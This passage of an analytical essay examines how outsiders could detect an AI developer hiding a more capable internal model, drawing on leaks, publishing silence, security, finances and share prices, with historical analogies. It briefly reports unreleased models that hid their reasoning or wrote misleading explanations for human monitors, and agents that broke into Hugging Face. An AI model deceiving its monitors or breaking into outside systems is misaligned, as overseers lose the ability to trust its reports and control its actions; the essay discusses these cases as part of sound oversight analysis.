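But AI systems also cause leaks, as the accidents of 2026 showed. A company that replaced its researchers with thousands of agents would have fewer human leaks but more chances of an accident, at least until it could control the agents reliably.

The transition would also be hard to hide from the staff it displaced. Thousands of researchers would notice their work disappearing and could guess why. Similarly, Grimes expected that when a conspiracy gets rid of members, the resulting panic and disunity would make each remaining person more likely to talk. A company could avoid mass redundancies by keeping people busy on the old product, but that would be expensive.

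It is also unclear whether the last 50 people would be unusually discreet. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, said more senior employees tend to be more worried. The last 50 would also know far more than an ordinary employee does now, so any one of them could do more damage by leaking.

How soon this could happen is uncertain. Transformer reported that in March 2026 OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of tasks on a test built from real obstacles in the company's research and engineering. The models have improved a great deal since then. A developer would still need people to run its data centres and deal with suppliers, but many of them could do their jobs without knowing which model the chips were running.

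### The November 2026 report

An employee who talks to a journalist can give details about the model itself that resignations and hiring patterns don't reveal. The strongest recent case is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, by the Axios reporter Madison Mills (24 November 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told her that both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills also reported that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the humans monitoring them. According to her article, staff were arguing about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and some wanted to stop training new models entirely.

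Two dozen sources are a lot for a story about secret technology, but their accounts are not all independent. Colleagues hear the same presentations and repeat the same rumours, so a few people with direct experience of the models could account for much of the testimony. Many of the sources also wanted to influence a decision about release. The company spokespeople Mills quoted addressed safety and didn't dispute the claim about ability, which mildly supports it.

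The report is much vaguer about the size of the gap. "Far more powerful" could mean the gap between two ordinary model generations or something much larger, and Mills gives no test scores that would settle it. She notes that the internal models hadn't yet surpassed humans in virtually every field.

By then the public already had good reason to believe the basic claim, since Mills could cite the mathematical proofs and the Hugging Face break-in as public displays of what unreleased models could do. Her sources added detail and alarm to a story the developers had partly told. If the companies had kept quiet about everything else, readers would have had to rely on anonymous sources.

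The report also came after insiders' views had begun to change. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that the mood among people he knew at AI laboratories had shifted in June. That is one man's impression, but if he is right, a widely shared worry took about five months to become a detailed news story, even though neither company was attempting full concealment.

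### Being believed

Grimes assumed that a single leak ends a secret. For AI, this is the least realistic part of his model, because outsiders usually cannot check what an insider claims. When Coxon and his colleagues spoke out, Axios wrote that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it would be reckless to ignore people who could see unreleased models. Critics said that OpenAI and Anthropic were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. A frightened researcher, a publicist or a forger could make much the same statement.

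A claim is more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it, which is why a resignation is more credible than an anonymous quotation. Details that others can check add much more credibility, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a military laboratory in the city, which had already drawn attention in satellite pictures, but some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. For ten years outsiders knew about both the laboratory and the outbreak but disagreed about what had caused the deaths.

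In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Leningrad institute belonging to the supposedly civilian organisation Biopreparat, defected to Britain. He told British officials that Biopreparat was the cover for a weapons programme much bigger than they had imagined, and he could name institutes and explain what each one did. American and British inspectors visited four of the sites in January 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and in 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

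Pasechnik's testimony was so valuable because it explained evidence that Western governments already had. Similarly, an AI company employee who allocates chips could help explain the compute account by telling outsiders which cluster to ask about. The cloud company that owns the cluster would have records to compare.

The Soviet case also shows how long a large secret can last when talking is dangerous. Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years when Pasechnik left, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. If 30,000 of them had known its purpose, Grimes's highest rate would have made a leak almost certain within five years, while his lowest rate gives an 82% chance of one over 15 years. Most employees probably knew only their own part, which lowers these chances. AI companies can't imprison people for talking, so their secrets should come out sooner.

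### What the law protects

An employee who wants to report a hidden model has limited legal protection. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing staff who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated SB 53. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

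A programmer who told a newspaper that the company had a secret model far ahead of its competitors' would probably not be protected. The programmer's job might not be covered, newspapers aren't on the list of protected recipients, and a large lead over competitors doesn't count as a catastrophe. The company could then treat the disclosure as an ordinary breach of confidence.

The case is stronger if the company has a duty to report. SB 53 also requires developers to send California's emergency services office regular reports on risks from models they use internally, as Buck mentions. If a developer left a dangerous hidden model out of those reports, it would arguably break the law, and a safety employee who told the attorney general would be reporting a violation. The attorney general could demand the company's records and find out whether the employee was right, which a journalist cannot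 do even with two dozen anonymous sources. But the public might learn nothing until the investigation ended.

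## Secrecy and silence as evidence

Even without a source inside a company, outsiders can notice when its people stop talking. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, looked for new research on nuclear fission and found that American journals had stopped printing any. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to argue for a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

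### Why Flyorov was right

Flyorov knew the field had been active. Physicists had published nearly 100 papers on fission in the year after its discovery, and many important questions were still open. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium sometimes splits without anything striking it. American laboratories would normally have hurried to check this result, but none responded in print. A passage that the bookseller Ptak quotes lists this silence among the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

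The physicists who had been publishing on fission in America, such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, were also well known, so a reader could list them and see that they had all stopped. Illness or a change of subject might explain why one physicist stopped publishing, but was unlikely to explain why a whole field did so at once.

The silence also began abruptly. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces it to the physicists themselves. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy since early 1939, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to take part, and publication continued. On 15 June 1940, the journal *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists about the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Within a few weeks, a committee led by Gregory Breit was deciding which American papers on fission could appear.

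Flyorov had to explain why an active field, with many researchers he could name, had very suddenly stopped publishing. A secret project was a good explanation because fission had obvious military uses.

Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that most American physicists soon moved to war work, which also cut the flow of papers to Breit's committee almost to nothing. Other subjects went quiet too. TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that a meeting of the American Physical Society had 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more, and that chemists had dropped explosives, plastics and rubber from their meeting. TIME also told its readers about the voluntary censorship and about secret atom-smashing research at the University of California. Flyorov had worked out part of this from journals.

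Flyorov was also lucky in his timing. According to Smyth, approved American uranium projects totalled only about $300,000 by November 1941, when a single wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. The government did not decide to enlarge the programme until that December. If Flyorov had drawn the same conclusion in the autumn of 1940, he would have been right that the Americans were keeping a secret, but he would have greatly overestimated the size of the programme.

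Germany's silence would have misled him more. According to Weart, German scientists had also withheld fission papers since the war began in September 1939. But Germany essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb, as Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). An outsider could infer from silence that a country's physicists thought fission mattered in wartime, but not how far they had got.

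Secrecy also kept the most useful details hidden. In 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. They kept the measurement secret. German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly, abandoned carbon and spent the war short of the rare alternative, deuterium. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. A foreign reader could notice that Fermi had stopped publishing, but could not learn from this that carbon worked.

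Flyorov's letter may not have had much effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. In October 1941, a spy had already sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on the report, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, including information about German work.

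### Unravelling

Economists have a more general argument about silence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people who can prove what they know may end up revealing it without being forced to. Their examples involved sellers, who want buyers to overestimate their goods. A developer with a hidden model wants outsiders to underestimate what it has, so by the same argument its silence may suggest greater capability.

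Imagine five developers whose best internal models are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead of anything public. Each wants to seem as little ahead as possible, to avoid attention from regulators and rivals, and each can prove its true lead. Outsiders know the five leads but not which developer has which. They assume any silent developer has the average lead of all the silent ones.

| Leads of the silent developers (months) | Outsiders' guess | Who would gain by disclosing |
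|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 | The developers at 0 and 3 |
| 6, 9, 12 | 9 | The developer at 6 |
| 9, 12 | 10.5 | The developer at 9 |
| 12 | 12 | Nobody |

Unravelling begins with the two least advanced developers, which publish the truth because silence makes them look more advanced than they are. That raises the average capability of the developers still silent, which gives the next one a reason to publish. In the end only the developer with the 12-month lead stays silent, and outsiders know exactly what it has.

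The argument that silence suggests a hidden lead depends heavily on whether a developer without one can prove it. A developer can let outsiders test a model, but it can't easily prove that it has no better one. A developer with no lead may also choose to stay silent because, although it might like regulators to know this, it would much rather investors didn't.

Ronald Dye found another weakness in 1985, when he studied why company managers keep information from investors. Investors often don't know whether a manager has any news to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay quiet and pass for one with no news.

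To add Dye's point to the example, suppose there are five more developers with the same range of leads, but they haven't tested their newest models and so have no results to publish. Outsiders can't tell which developers these are. The tested developers at 0, 3 and 6 months still disclose, but those at 9 and 12 stay silent, as do the five untested ones. These seven silent developers have an average lead of 51 / 7, or about 7.3 months. The tested developer at 9 months would now look worse if it disclosed than if it stayed silent, so the unravelling stops, and outsiders estimate the lead of the one at 12 months to be only about seven.

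This is much closer to the position of AI developers. Outsiders usually don't know whether a company has finished training a new model, let alone tested it. They know more when a company has promised a flagship model and not delivered it, or when the law requires a report, because then they at least know what to ask for.

### Whether people notice silence

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested unravelling in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. If everybody reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence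 as a 1.

The senders mostly showed high numbers but often hid low ones. When they showed nothing, many receivers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, so it made sense to hide low numbers. Receivers did better when the experimenters repeatedly told them what the hidden numbers had been.

The experiment made it unusually easy for receivers to be suspicious of silence. They knew that the sender had a number, what values it could take, and whether the sender wanted them to guess too high or too low. Outsiders watching an AI company know none of these things for certain. They also can't learn from feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards when the company stayed silent to hide something.

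But people who follow AI closely often make the opposite mistake, as some did over the missing GPT-5. The experiment is probably a better guide to officials and members of the public, who rarely think about unreleased models, than to people who collect rumours about such models.

### Research papers that stop

AI companies used to publish much more about how their models work. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety as the reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in April 2026 that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

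An industry-wide decline in publishing has an obvious innocent explanation, since methods are worth money and rivals copy them. It resembles the general quiet in American physics in 1942 more than the silence limited to fission. It also doesn't show which developer might have a hidden model.

Share offerings are another ordinary cause of silence. American securities law limits what a company can say to promote itself before it sells shares to the public, and lawyers tend to advise even more caution than the law requires. Anthropic was in this position before its listing in November 2026. But a company can generally keep releasing the kind of factual business information it already published regularly. So the rules are a better explanation for a cancelled interview than for a research team that stops writing papers, and they can't explain silence that lasts long after the listing.

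Counting papers would be a poor test. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and a company could publish any number of theorems while hiding how it trained the model that proved them. Flyorov's method was better because he looked at publications on one subject.

The equivalent today would be a team that had regularly published on a subject such as using AI to automate AI research. Competition alone would be a poor explanation if the team's papers stopped within a few weeks while its members stayed at the company, and both their colleagues in other subjects and rival teams in the same subject kept publishing. Waiting would also help distinguish a ban from a policy of delaying each paper by six months, since the delay would cause only one gap before papers resumed at the usual rate.

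Even this pattern could come from failure. The comparison company in the reference scenario had a disappointing training run, so it would hardly want to publish the details, and it might move the team to other work. If 40% of developers with a hidden model showed the pattern in a given year and 8% of those without one did (both figures are guesses), the likelihood ratio would be 5, which would raise a 5% suspicion of a hidden model to about 21%. That would justify asking questions, but a hidden model would still be the less likely explanation.

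A careful developer could also avoid stopping publication abruptly. Breit's committee cleared papers it judged harmless, and a developer that did the same would publish less but leave no obvious gap.

### Locked rooms and security staff

Secret projects need security measures, which staff and sometimes outsiders can see. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and restricted which employees could discuss certain projects. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project.

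Developers have a good reason for such measures even if they hide nothing, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five levels of protection proposed by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. The highest is meant to withstand state spying operations with 1,000 or more people, which might recruit employees, tamper with hardware and analyse a building's power use. At that level, a developer might keep the weights in a sealed building, forbid phones inside and require two people to approve sensitive actions.

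Tighter security doesn't by itself show that a developer is hiding a model, because developers also protect models they sell. Anthropic tightened security around its model weights in May 2025 as a precaution for the launch of Claude Opus 4, which it was selling to the public. The measures included limits on how quickly data could leave its systems.

The accidents of 2026 gave developers a second reason to tighten security, because they now have to contain their own models as well as keep out thieves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, any responsible developer would isolate more machines and hire people to watch them, so security hiring that follows a public incident is almost useless as evidence of a hidden model. Hiring that only keeps pace with a company's growth is almost useless too, because a company valued at more than a trillion dollars needs a lot of security staff.

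Outsiders can learn more from what the restrictions protect. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Other employees could still use the model and know its name. If a company also stops experienced researchers from learning that a model exists, or what a large group of chips is for, it is protecting something besides the weights.

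OpenAI restricted some conversation about o1 before putting the model on sale, so such restrictions can be ordinary product secrecy. They are more suspicious if they last for years without a product. However, outsiders would rarely see them directly. Job adverts might show that a company wants investigators who specialise in disloyal employees, but only an insider can say what those investigators are protecting. This evidence therefore depends on leaks, which the restrictions make less likely.

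Security also makes outside checks harder. Acharya and Delaney want governments to have more insight into internal models, and they want developers to protect those models better from theft. A company could cite security, perhaps sincerely, as a reason to resist giving governments that insight.

### Travel limits

In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

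This could have happened without the employees knowing about anything extraordinary. DeepSeek had become world famous two months earlier with R1, a model that anyone could download. Rivals wanted to know how the company had trained it so cheaply and would have been glad to hire the people who did. Chinese officials also had reason to worry that a foreign government might detain or question the employees. The models DeepSeek released over the following year were competitive with American ones but not far ahead, and no evidence has emerged that it was hiding anything better.

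Who the limits apply to matters more than whether they exist. Limits on founders and the best-known researchers could be explained by a fear of poaching, and a rule that covers several companies at once probably comes from the government. Sudden limits on an obscure team with no known product would be harder to explain, especially if its members also stopped publishing and attending conferences.

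American developers can't simply take their employees' passports. They can tell staff to leave work laptops at home when they travel, but banks and defence contractors do that too. By late 2026 a developer worried about theft would have an ordinary reason for such a rule, so a single company's rule would be very weak evidence about its models.

### The Data Encryption Standard

Outsiders can be right that an organisation is hiding something but wrong about what it is. In the 1970s the US government adopted an IBM cipher as a public standard for protecting data, called the Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had advised IBM. The final version had a shorter key than an earlier IBM cipher and revised tables for scrambling the data. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the tables.

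Critics suspected that the Data Encryption Standard contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA breaks codes and so had a motive to weaken this one. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but the committee published little of the technical evidence, and many cryptographers remained unconvinced.

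In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. It worked very well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against the Data Encryption Standard. Four years later Don Coppersmith, one of the standard's designers at IBM, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the method to other countries.

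The silence therefore concealed an important lead of about 16 years over public research. The critics had access to the tables throughout, but they couldn't see what the tables were for until somebody rediscovered the attack. Outsiders might similarly notice an odd choice in an AI product and suspect secret research, but be unable to tell whether the choice reflected a breakthrough, a flaw or a mistake.

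The critics were right about the short key. The NSA had pressed for an even shorter one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had calculated in the 1970s what such a machine would cost. Anybody could check their arithmetic, so this part of the criticism didn't depend on guessing why anyone was silent.

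### Iraq before 2003

The case of Iraq is a reason to be careful about treating secrecy as evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors oversee the destruction of banned weapons. Iraq destroyed much of its stock that summer, but secretly and without full records. Until 1995 it also denied having had a biological weapons programme, and it obstructed inspectors for years.

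Western intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported the following year that it had found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein had wanted sanctions lifted, so he had a reason to prove that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran to fear that he might still have some. Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret, so it couldn't easily prove they were gone even when it tried.

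Unravelling fails here because Iraq had little means of proving that its news was harmless, and some reason to keep others in doubt. An AI developer with an unimpressive internal model might be in the same position. It can't prove that there is nothing better on its servers, and rumours of a secret breakthrough may help it raise money.

Iraq's attempts to comply also looked like concealment. Before the war, American intelligence intercepted a message in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who had studied captured Iraqi documents, explained that the regime was trying to make sure no trace of the old programmes remained. Analysts who remembered a decade of Iraqi deception took the message as further deception. A developer that tightened its records after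 an embarrassing accident could also appear to be hiding something.

Jervis, who had written about signals and indices in 1970, later studied this failure. He thought it was reasonable to conclude that Iraq probably had such weapons, but that the agencies had been far too certain. In 2005, a presidential commission found that analysts had come to demand proof that Iraq had no active programmes and had attributed missing evidence to Iraqi deception.

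Bayes' rule doesn't allow that, because a search that finds nothing is also evidence. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before the invasion. They found no stockpiles. Each time a site that the agencies had thought likely to contain weapons turned out to be empty, the agencies should have lowered their estimate of the chance that Iraq had them.

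## Financing, spending and market prices

Investors and lenders ask to see AI companies' accounts before handing over money, though these companies face no inspectors like the ones the UN sent to Iraq. A hidden model is expensive. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a project that uses 100,000 of them costs about $1.75 billion a year, excluding salaries.

Several groups each see part of this spending. Shareholders see the developer's accounts, and lenders see the contracts and income meant to cover their loans. Chip makers, cloud companies and utilities see its orders and bills. Together they know how much the developer spends and whom it pays, but not necessarily what the money is for.

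### Where the money could come from

The simplest way for a developer to fund the project is with revenue from its older products. In late November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. That implies sales of about $37.5 billion, so a company of that size could pay for the project with less than 5% of its revenue. Its accounts would show somewhat higher research spending, but a failed training run would have the same effect. As its products aged, however, the developer would lose customers to better ones. If it kept spending heavily on research for years while its sales shrank, it would start to look odd, although a struggling company trying to catch up might show the same pattern.

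A developer could also show its model to a few private investors in confidence. Outsiders might then notice investors paying far more for the company than its sales justify. More people would also know the secret, including investors who turned the deal down and so have no stake in keeping it.

Governments can hide payments from the public very well. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Congress approved the money although only a few members knew what it was for. If a government secretly paid an AI developer, the public might see a large contract with a vague description, or nothing at all.

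Finally, the developer could use the model in another business, such as trading shares. Brokers, exchanges and tax authorities would see the profits. American rules also require managers of more than $100 million in listed shares to disclose their holdings every quarter, but a fund that buys and sells within a day may have little to disclose. Large profits would be weak evidence of a hidden model, since some trading firms earned them for decades before frontier models existed. The hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, paid for DeepSeek's research with money from trading, and there is no sign that it had a hidden model.

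### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best test of whether a developer can raise billions without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024, and by September investors valued it at $5 billion. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal report that investors were putting in about $2 billion in the next round, at a valuation of $30 billion. SSI then had about 20 employees and had said it wouldn't release a product until it had built superintelligence, AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

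SSI was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 and had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. A source told The Information that Nvidia had invested several billion dollars. The following month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion and suggested that SSI might soon show its first product.

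A developer can raise billions without a product, at least if its founder is famous enough. Investors agreed to the $5 billion valuation about three months after SSI started, when it had hardly had time to build a remarkable model. They were probably paying for Sutskever's reputation, so a high price for a company with no sales can be explained without a hidden model. The sixfold rise over the next six months could mean that SSI had shown investors something impressive, but investors were also paying more for AI companies in general.

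The funding does put a rough limit on how much computing power SSI had. Even if it had spent $3 billion solely on renting chips, at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, it could have averaged only about 86,000 H100-equivalents over its first two years. That is less than the reference scenario's hidden project uses, and about a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true figure was probably much lower, though Google, whose parent company invested in SSI, might have charged it less than the market price.

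SSI had been using Google's chips. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the Nvidia deal to multiply its computing power by ten within a year. Sutskever said at the time that SSI had research worth scaling up, which suggests that it hadn't yet done so. But he also argues that progress now depends more on new ideas than on more chips, according to *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026). If he is right, outsiders can't infer much about how capable SSI's models are from a limit on its chips.

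Exame also reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research. Nvidia has experts who can judge such work, and it risked several billion dollars on their judgement, so its investment is better evidence than praise. However, some of that money will presumably come back as chip orders. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, so it doesn't need to believe that SSI is ahead of everyone else. Outsiders could reasonably conclude, at most, that Nvidia saw promising research.

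SSI's staff reveal very little about the company. SSI discourages them from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and job candidates must put their phones in a signal-blocking box before entering the office, according to JNS. In the best-known staff change, Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive and co-founder, left in June 2025 and joined Meta. A hidden model would have given him a reason to stay, so his departure is weak evidence that SSI didn't have one at the time.

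### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

Outsiders might learn more from share prices than from funding rounds, because people with private knowledge can profit by trading on it. The economist Armen Alchian showed how this could work at RAND in 1954. He and his colleagues knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb but not which metal it used. The candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and their colleague Herman Kahn refused to say which was right.

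Alchian looked up the producers of each metal in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Shares in one company, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen sharply, while the others had hardly moved. He circulated his conclusion in a paper, but the head of RAND told him to suppress it, and no copy is known to survive.

Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from prices printed in the Wall Street Journal. He left out large companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse, because a single metal made too little difference to their profits. He then compared the remaining companies' shares around Castle Bravo, the test of 1 March 1954. Bravo was the first American test of a bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The figures for January and February below follow from the prices he lists:

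| Company | Metal | January–February 1954 | March 1954 | Whole of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | n/a | +5% | +2% | +43% |

Lithium Corporation stood out even before the test, when nobody could be sure that the fuel would work. Alchian recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing his paper in January, but in Newhard's data the shares were at about $5 at the end of December 1953 and didn't reach $13 until 23 March, three weeks after Bravo. Alchian may have noticed the pattern later than he remembered, or seen a much smaller rise.

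Lithium's use in the bomb was also less secret than the story suggests. On 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. Some buyers may have read that article. Others may have liked the company's ordinary business, since demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was growing and the company's profit for the first half of 1954 was almost double that of a year earlier. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) confirmed Alchian's finding with more rigorous statistics, although the results depend somewhat on which period counts as normal.

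The method worked because Lithium Corporation was tiny and the bomb needed a lot of lithium. Its sales were only $2.3 million in 1953 and had grown more than fivefold by 1956. People who knew about the bomb programme could also buy the company's shares with little legal risk, because American courts didn't establish the modern rule against insider trading until the 1960s.

Alchian's question was also easier than that of someone looking for a hidden model, because he already knew that the secret project existed and had only four metals to choose from. A random guess had a 25% chance of being right. If the price pattern was ten times as likely for the right metal as for a wrong one, it raised that chance to 77%. Evidence of the same strength would raise the probability of a hidden model from 5% to only 34%.

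### Why AI suppliers are different

Unlike Lithium Corporation's shares, Nvidia's would not move noticeably because of a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would use at most about half a per cent of the 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. Nvidia's shares also swing sharply for other reasons. In November 2026 they had their worst week since 2008 and then rose nearly 30% in a day when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

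Shares in AI companies and their suppliers often rise and fall together. *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026) describes Anthropic falling on 20 November alongside Amazon and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. An analyst can control for a general movement like this by comparing each supplier with its competitors, much as Newhard compared lithium with the other metals. But the comparison is useful only if the hidden project favours one supplier over the rest.

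A small listed company that supplied a single developer with an unusual part, such as a new kind of networking equipment, would be a closer match to Lithium Corporation. Its shares might jump when a large secret order came in. But a hidden model that ran on the same chips as everyone else's wouldn't need such a part, and even if it did, the jump would be evidence only of new capacity.

### Anthropic's shares in November 2026

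A developer's own shares might react more directly to news of a hidden model. The earliest cases come from Anthropic, the first frontier AI company to list its shares, and they are not encouraging.

On 24 November, the day of the Axios report on unreleased models, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 for the first time. They closed at $81.91, according to Vedomosti's *Котировки Anthropic в ходе основной сессии снизились до $75,61* (2026). IBTimes UK mentions the fall at the end of its article about the Axios report but doesn't claim that the report caused it.

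The shares started trading on 19 November at $111.50 and had fallen by more than a fifth, to about $87.50, by the close on 23 November, before the report came out. The Straits Times attributes the fall to high valuations, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates and a wider sell-off of technology shares, and doesn't mention Axios. The report might have added to the selling, but there is no good evidence that it did. It is also unclear whether the report should have raised or lowered the price, since investors could like the news that Anthropic had a much more powerful model and dislike the news that it was hard to control.

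Less than a week later, the shares rose sharply on a rumour about a secret capability. Anthropic had shared an unpublished result with a small group of cryptographers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*. Stories about the result spread, the most alarming being that the company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. The shares reached $107 on Monday 30 November, up 36% in five days, according to Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*.

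That evening Anthropic published papers on possible weaknesses in newer encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers, a much less urgent problem. The rumour was right that Anthropic had an unpublished result but badly wrong about what the result was. If investors had bought the shares mainly because they thought RSA was broken, the price should have dropped when they learned otherwise. But it was holding up on Tuesday morning, according to Tangermann's follow-up, *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*.

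Investors had at least two other reasons to buy that Monday. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and that its shares rose about 7% at the opening. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of its models. An outsider who saw only the price couldn't have separated the effect of the rumour from the effects of the delay and the index funds' buying.

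Most other developers give outsiders even less information. OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Until then, outsiders get a new price only when the company raises money or lets staff sell shares. Google and Meta are listed, but advertising brings in most of their revenue, so news from an AI laboratory is only one of many influences on their share prices.

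### Insiders who buy and sell

Executives and directors of listed American companies must report trades in their own company's shares within two business days. The public learned from these reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million the day after the company's listing. Someone who expected a secret model to make the company far more valuable would have a reason to wait before selling.

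But the Amodeis sold to the banks that ran the share offering, and the figures work out at about $83 a share, the offer price. The sale therefore looks like part of the offering, which the company would have planned in advance, rather than a reaction to anything its models had done that week. Founders also sell shares to pay tax or to diversify. A large purchase by an executive would be more informative, because executives have fewer ordinary reasons to buy.

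The engineers who know most about a model usually don't have to publish their trades. Anthropic let some employees sell part of their holdings from the first day and tied later sales to its earnings announcements, so the timing of many sales will depend on those dates. American law also forbids insiders to trade on important nonpublic information. If insiders obey this law, a hidden model will affect the price less than the lithium secret may have in 1954.

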